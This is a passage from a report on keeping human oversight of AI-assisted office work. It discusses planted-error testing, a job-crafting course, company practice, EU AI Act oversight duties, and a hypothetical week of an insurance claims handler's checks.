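The test has to be realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who has learned to spot a badly inserted gun might score well and still miss a real one. An office would have the same problem if all its planted errors were obvious arithmetic mistakes but its AI's real errors were plausible but unsupported assumptions.

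Judging individual workers takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners are meant to find. Suppose an analyst gets one planted error a week and catches 40 of 50 in a year. Her measured catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If a team of ten catches 400 of 500, the range narrows to 76–83%. An employer can therefore learn within a year how well a team is doing, but should be slow to conclude that one member is careless.

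The main drawbacks of planting errors are that an expert has to spend time writing convincing ones and someone has to make sure none reaches a client. A worker can't do this alone because she can't hide an error from herself. But two colleagues could do it for each other by occasionally adding an error to an AI draft before passing it on, then revealing it afterward.

### A job crafting course for AI

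In *Crafting the AI-Integrated Workplace*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, van Ingen (2025) tested a 14-day online course that taught people to redesign their own jobs. In the first of three modules, participants broke their work into subtasks and looked for ones where AI could help. In the second, they sought resources, such as advice from colleagues or time to experiment. In the third, they looked for ways to simplify demanding work, for example by saving good prompts for reuse. Each module had a video and exercises, and ended with a concrete goal for the next two days.

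The study compared people who took the course with people who didn't, using surveys two weeks apart. It was only partly randomized. A script randomly assigned 140 outside volunteers, but van Ingen moved 15 employees of one company from the training group to the comparison group, and put 48 people who signed up late into the training group. Many participants also dropped out, especially from the training group, where only 28 of the 82 people who filled in the first survey finished, compared with 33 of 49 in the comparison group. Those who stuck with the course may have been the ones it suited.

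Compared with the other group, people who finished the course used AI more often, did more to simplify their work and thought AI fitted their tasks better. They did not seek more resources or feel that AI fitted their own abilities better, and they reported no direct gain in adaptability, proactivity or innovativeness.

The three gains that Van Ingen describes as large look smaller on the original scales. The score for simplifying work rose from 3.59 to 3.78 out of 5 in the training group and fell from 3.60 to 3.51 in the comparison group. The 0.28 difference between these changes is less than half the ordinary spread between people's scores at the start. The gain in how well AI fitted people's tasks was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included eight people who took the course after serving in the comparison group.

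For oversight, the course's main problem is that no exercise teaches people how to check the AI's output. Checking appears only in worked examples, one of which tells people to review the output "for accuracy and completeness", and the surveys did not measure whether they did. The course has people choose AI tasks from the subtasks they find "challenging or annoying", which could include work they cannot judge. It also suggests that people who find AI easy to use should schedule AI tasks for times when their energy or focus is low. This makes sense for managing a workday, but people judge a plausible draft poorly when they are tired.

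It would be easy to add a module on checking. Trainees could look for known errors in AI output from their own field, then compare how many they caught with how many they expected to catch. They could use what they learn about the errors they miss to decide which tasks to hand over to AI.

### How companies divided the redesign

Employers usually plan part of the redesign and leave the rest to workers. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than 20 companies, mainly large, established ones, between 2023 and 2025. Many combined projects chosen by management with tools that employees could use as they liked.

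In spring 2023, data scientists at an insurer given the pseudonym Lambda built a secure internal chatbot within weeks, and thousands of employees were soon using it after a ten-minute tutorial on security. The data scientists didn't know enough about their colleagues' work to say how best to use it, so they let people experiment. Meanwhile, managers collected more than 300 ideas for larger applications. A "responsible AI committee" reviewed them, and about 30 went into use.

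This division gives the most scrutiny to projects that management already knows about. An employee's private routine for summarizing claims gets no such review, although it could affect thousands of decisions if colleagues copy it. Armstrong and Shah found no company with a method for valuing the uses employees chose themselves. Companies treated the subscriptions as an ordinary expense, like new computers. A company that can't tell whether a routine saves money is unlikely to know whether it lets errors through.

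Some employers designed the work so that staff had less to check. One technology company used a language model only to sort customers' questions, then had conventional software send a fixed reply for each category. The model could still put a question in the wrong category, but it could not invent an answer. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, people who reviewed AI-drafted regulatory documents still needed to know the field, because a novice could not have judged whether a draft was reliable.

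Armstrong and Shah mostly interviewed managers, who are the least likely to know about informal changes, so their study is better evidence of what companies intended than of what workers did.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring employees' performance. The high-risk list does not cover most of the work discussed in this report, such as writing memos, forecasts and code.

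Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build these systems and requires them to design for effective human oversight. The design must enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it.

Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems, including employers, to take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions for use. These organizations must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the systems, and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

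The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, a few days before they would have taken effect. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. The amendment did not change the oversight requirements for stand-alone systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

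Competence and authority are close to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. But neither article requires employers to measure workers' catch rate or sets a minimum for it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard on its own, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained to question AI.

A worker's informal change to how she uses an AI system might put her employer in breach of Article 26. Suppose a company uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants, and the system's instructions tell recruiters to read every application it recommends rejecting. A recruiter starts reading only those near the cutoff. The employer has assigned a competent person with full authority, but she is no longer following the instructions. One lapse probably wouldn't put the employer in breach, because Article 26 requires "appropriate"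 measures rather than perfect compliance. If every recruiter did the same for a year and the employer had no way of noticing, it would be much harder to argue that its measures were appropriate.

When a recruiter pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the employer may take on the duties of the AI system's provider. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) explains that organizations take on these duties when they repurpose someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. The duties are far heavier than a deployer's and include technical documentation and risk management. It is unclear whether they would fall on an employer that had banned such use or did not know about it. An employer that knew and did nothing would be in a weaker position.

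The Act doesn't prohibit self-designed roles. Article 26 leaves employers free to organize their own staff and resources when implementing oversight. But an employer that lets workers design their own roles needs to know roughly how they do so.

### The dispute over fixed checking rules

One response is to write the checks down and require everyone to follow them. The best argument for this is that people usually drop voluntary checks first when they are busy. If a worker skips her practice or reads a draft less closely, nobody notices that day, and the harm may appear years later, if at all. A rule gives her permission to spend the time, and colleagues who skip the check no longer look more productive. The rule also lets others know what she has checked, which matters when workers don't mention that they used AI.

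When a high-risk system identifies a person by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 of the law already requires, as a general rule, that two competent people verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

But a rule can turn checking into a formality. Claude Code's permission requests were a fixed check on every action, yet users approved nearly all of them and paid testers missed most of the dangerous ones. More requests would hardly have helped. Asking a worker to question the chatbot before she accepts its answer could do more harm than good if the chatbot persuades her to drop a correct objection.

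Uniform rules also leave out what workers know. The oncologist who set aside the AI's plans for patients with unusual anatomy was using knowledge that a hospital-wide policy would probably not contain. If a policy had required equal time on every plan, he would have had less time for the difficult ones. Armstrong and Shah see a benefit in letting workers avoid AI where they don't trust it, and in comparing the results of different ways of using AI.

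But they also warn that workers can use AI as a shortcut to produce impressive work with hidden errors, which nobody is likely to trace back to them. They suggest holding workers accountable, with random checks like those in airport security. The two recommendations are compatible if the employer checks the results and lets workers choose their methods.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a rule requires. A worker can comply with a rule that says "confirm that you have reviewed this draft" just by clicking. But to catch a planted error, she has to look at the work, and to enter her own estimate before the AI's answer appears, she has to make one, even if carelessly. Employers can also test whether these checks help and drop the ones that don't.

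Workers have reason to want a say in how employers use planted errors to test them, since they know which checks are pointless and may fear that the employer will use the results against them. MIT Sloan's *Future of Work* page describes a labor agreement in which the health care company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions committed to including workers' input in decisions about AI. A similar agreement could settle how many planted errors workers get and who sees their scores.

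### A claims handler's week

In a hypothetical example, a home insurance claims handler has started using a chatbot to summarize each file and recommend a decision. She handles 100 claims a week. Each claim takes her 20 minutes if she reads the whole file and eight if she starts from the summary, so the chatbot saves her 20 hours a week.

The worker decides which claims to have summarized, what to ask the chatbot, which pages to open and when to phone the customer. Her employer requires only three checks.

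| Fixed check | Extra time per week | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| She decides five randomly chosen claims from the full file before the software shows her the summary | 75 minutes | She has lost the skill or never had it |
| One old claim returns to her queue with an error planted in the summary | 10 minutes | If her unaided decisions are good, she trusts the summaries too much |
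| She explains two past decisions to a colleague, one where she followed the chatbot and one where she overruled it | 15 minutes | She approves claims without knowing why, or rejects good advice |

The checks take 100 minutes, about 8% of the time she saves. The planted errors are in closed claims, so no customer gets a wrong payment. She has to explain her decision whether she agrees with the AI or overrules it, so that agreeing doesn't become an easy way to avoid questions.

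Suppose she and nine colleagues together catch 104 of 130 planted errors in the first three months, or 80%. Six months later they catch 78 of 130, or 60%. They still notice wrong amounts but have begun to miss policy exclusions that the summary leaves out. Their unaided decisions are as accurate as before, so they still have the skill but have stopped looking for things the chatbot doesn't mention.

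The employer doesn't have to ban the summaries or make everyone read every file. Some handlers might decide to open the exclusions page before reading the summary, while others ask the chatbot to quote every exclusion. The team can then compare how many of the next planted errors each group catches. If unaided decisions had also become worse, the team would need to do more claims without the chatbot. A new handler should start by doing most claims without it, because she hasn't yet learned what a missing exclusion looks like.

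Nobody has tested this combination of checks, and it could fail. Handlers might recognize old claims or warn each other about them, especially if the employer uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss. They might also come to see the random claims as a chore and rush through them. Both problems are easier to manage if the employer uses the scores mainly to compare ways of working. If a handler opens half as many pages as her colleagues but catches just as many planted errors over a year or two, the employer has no reason to make her read more.
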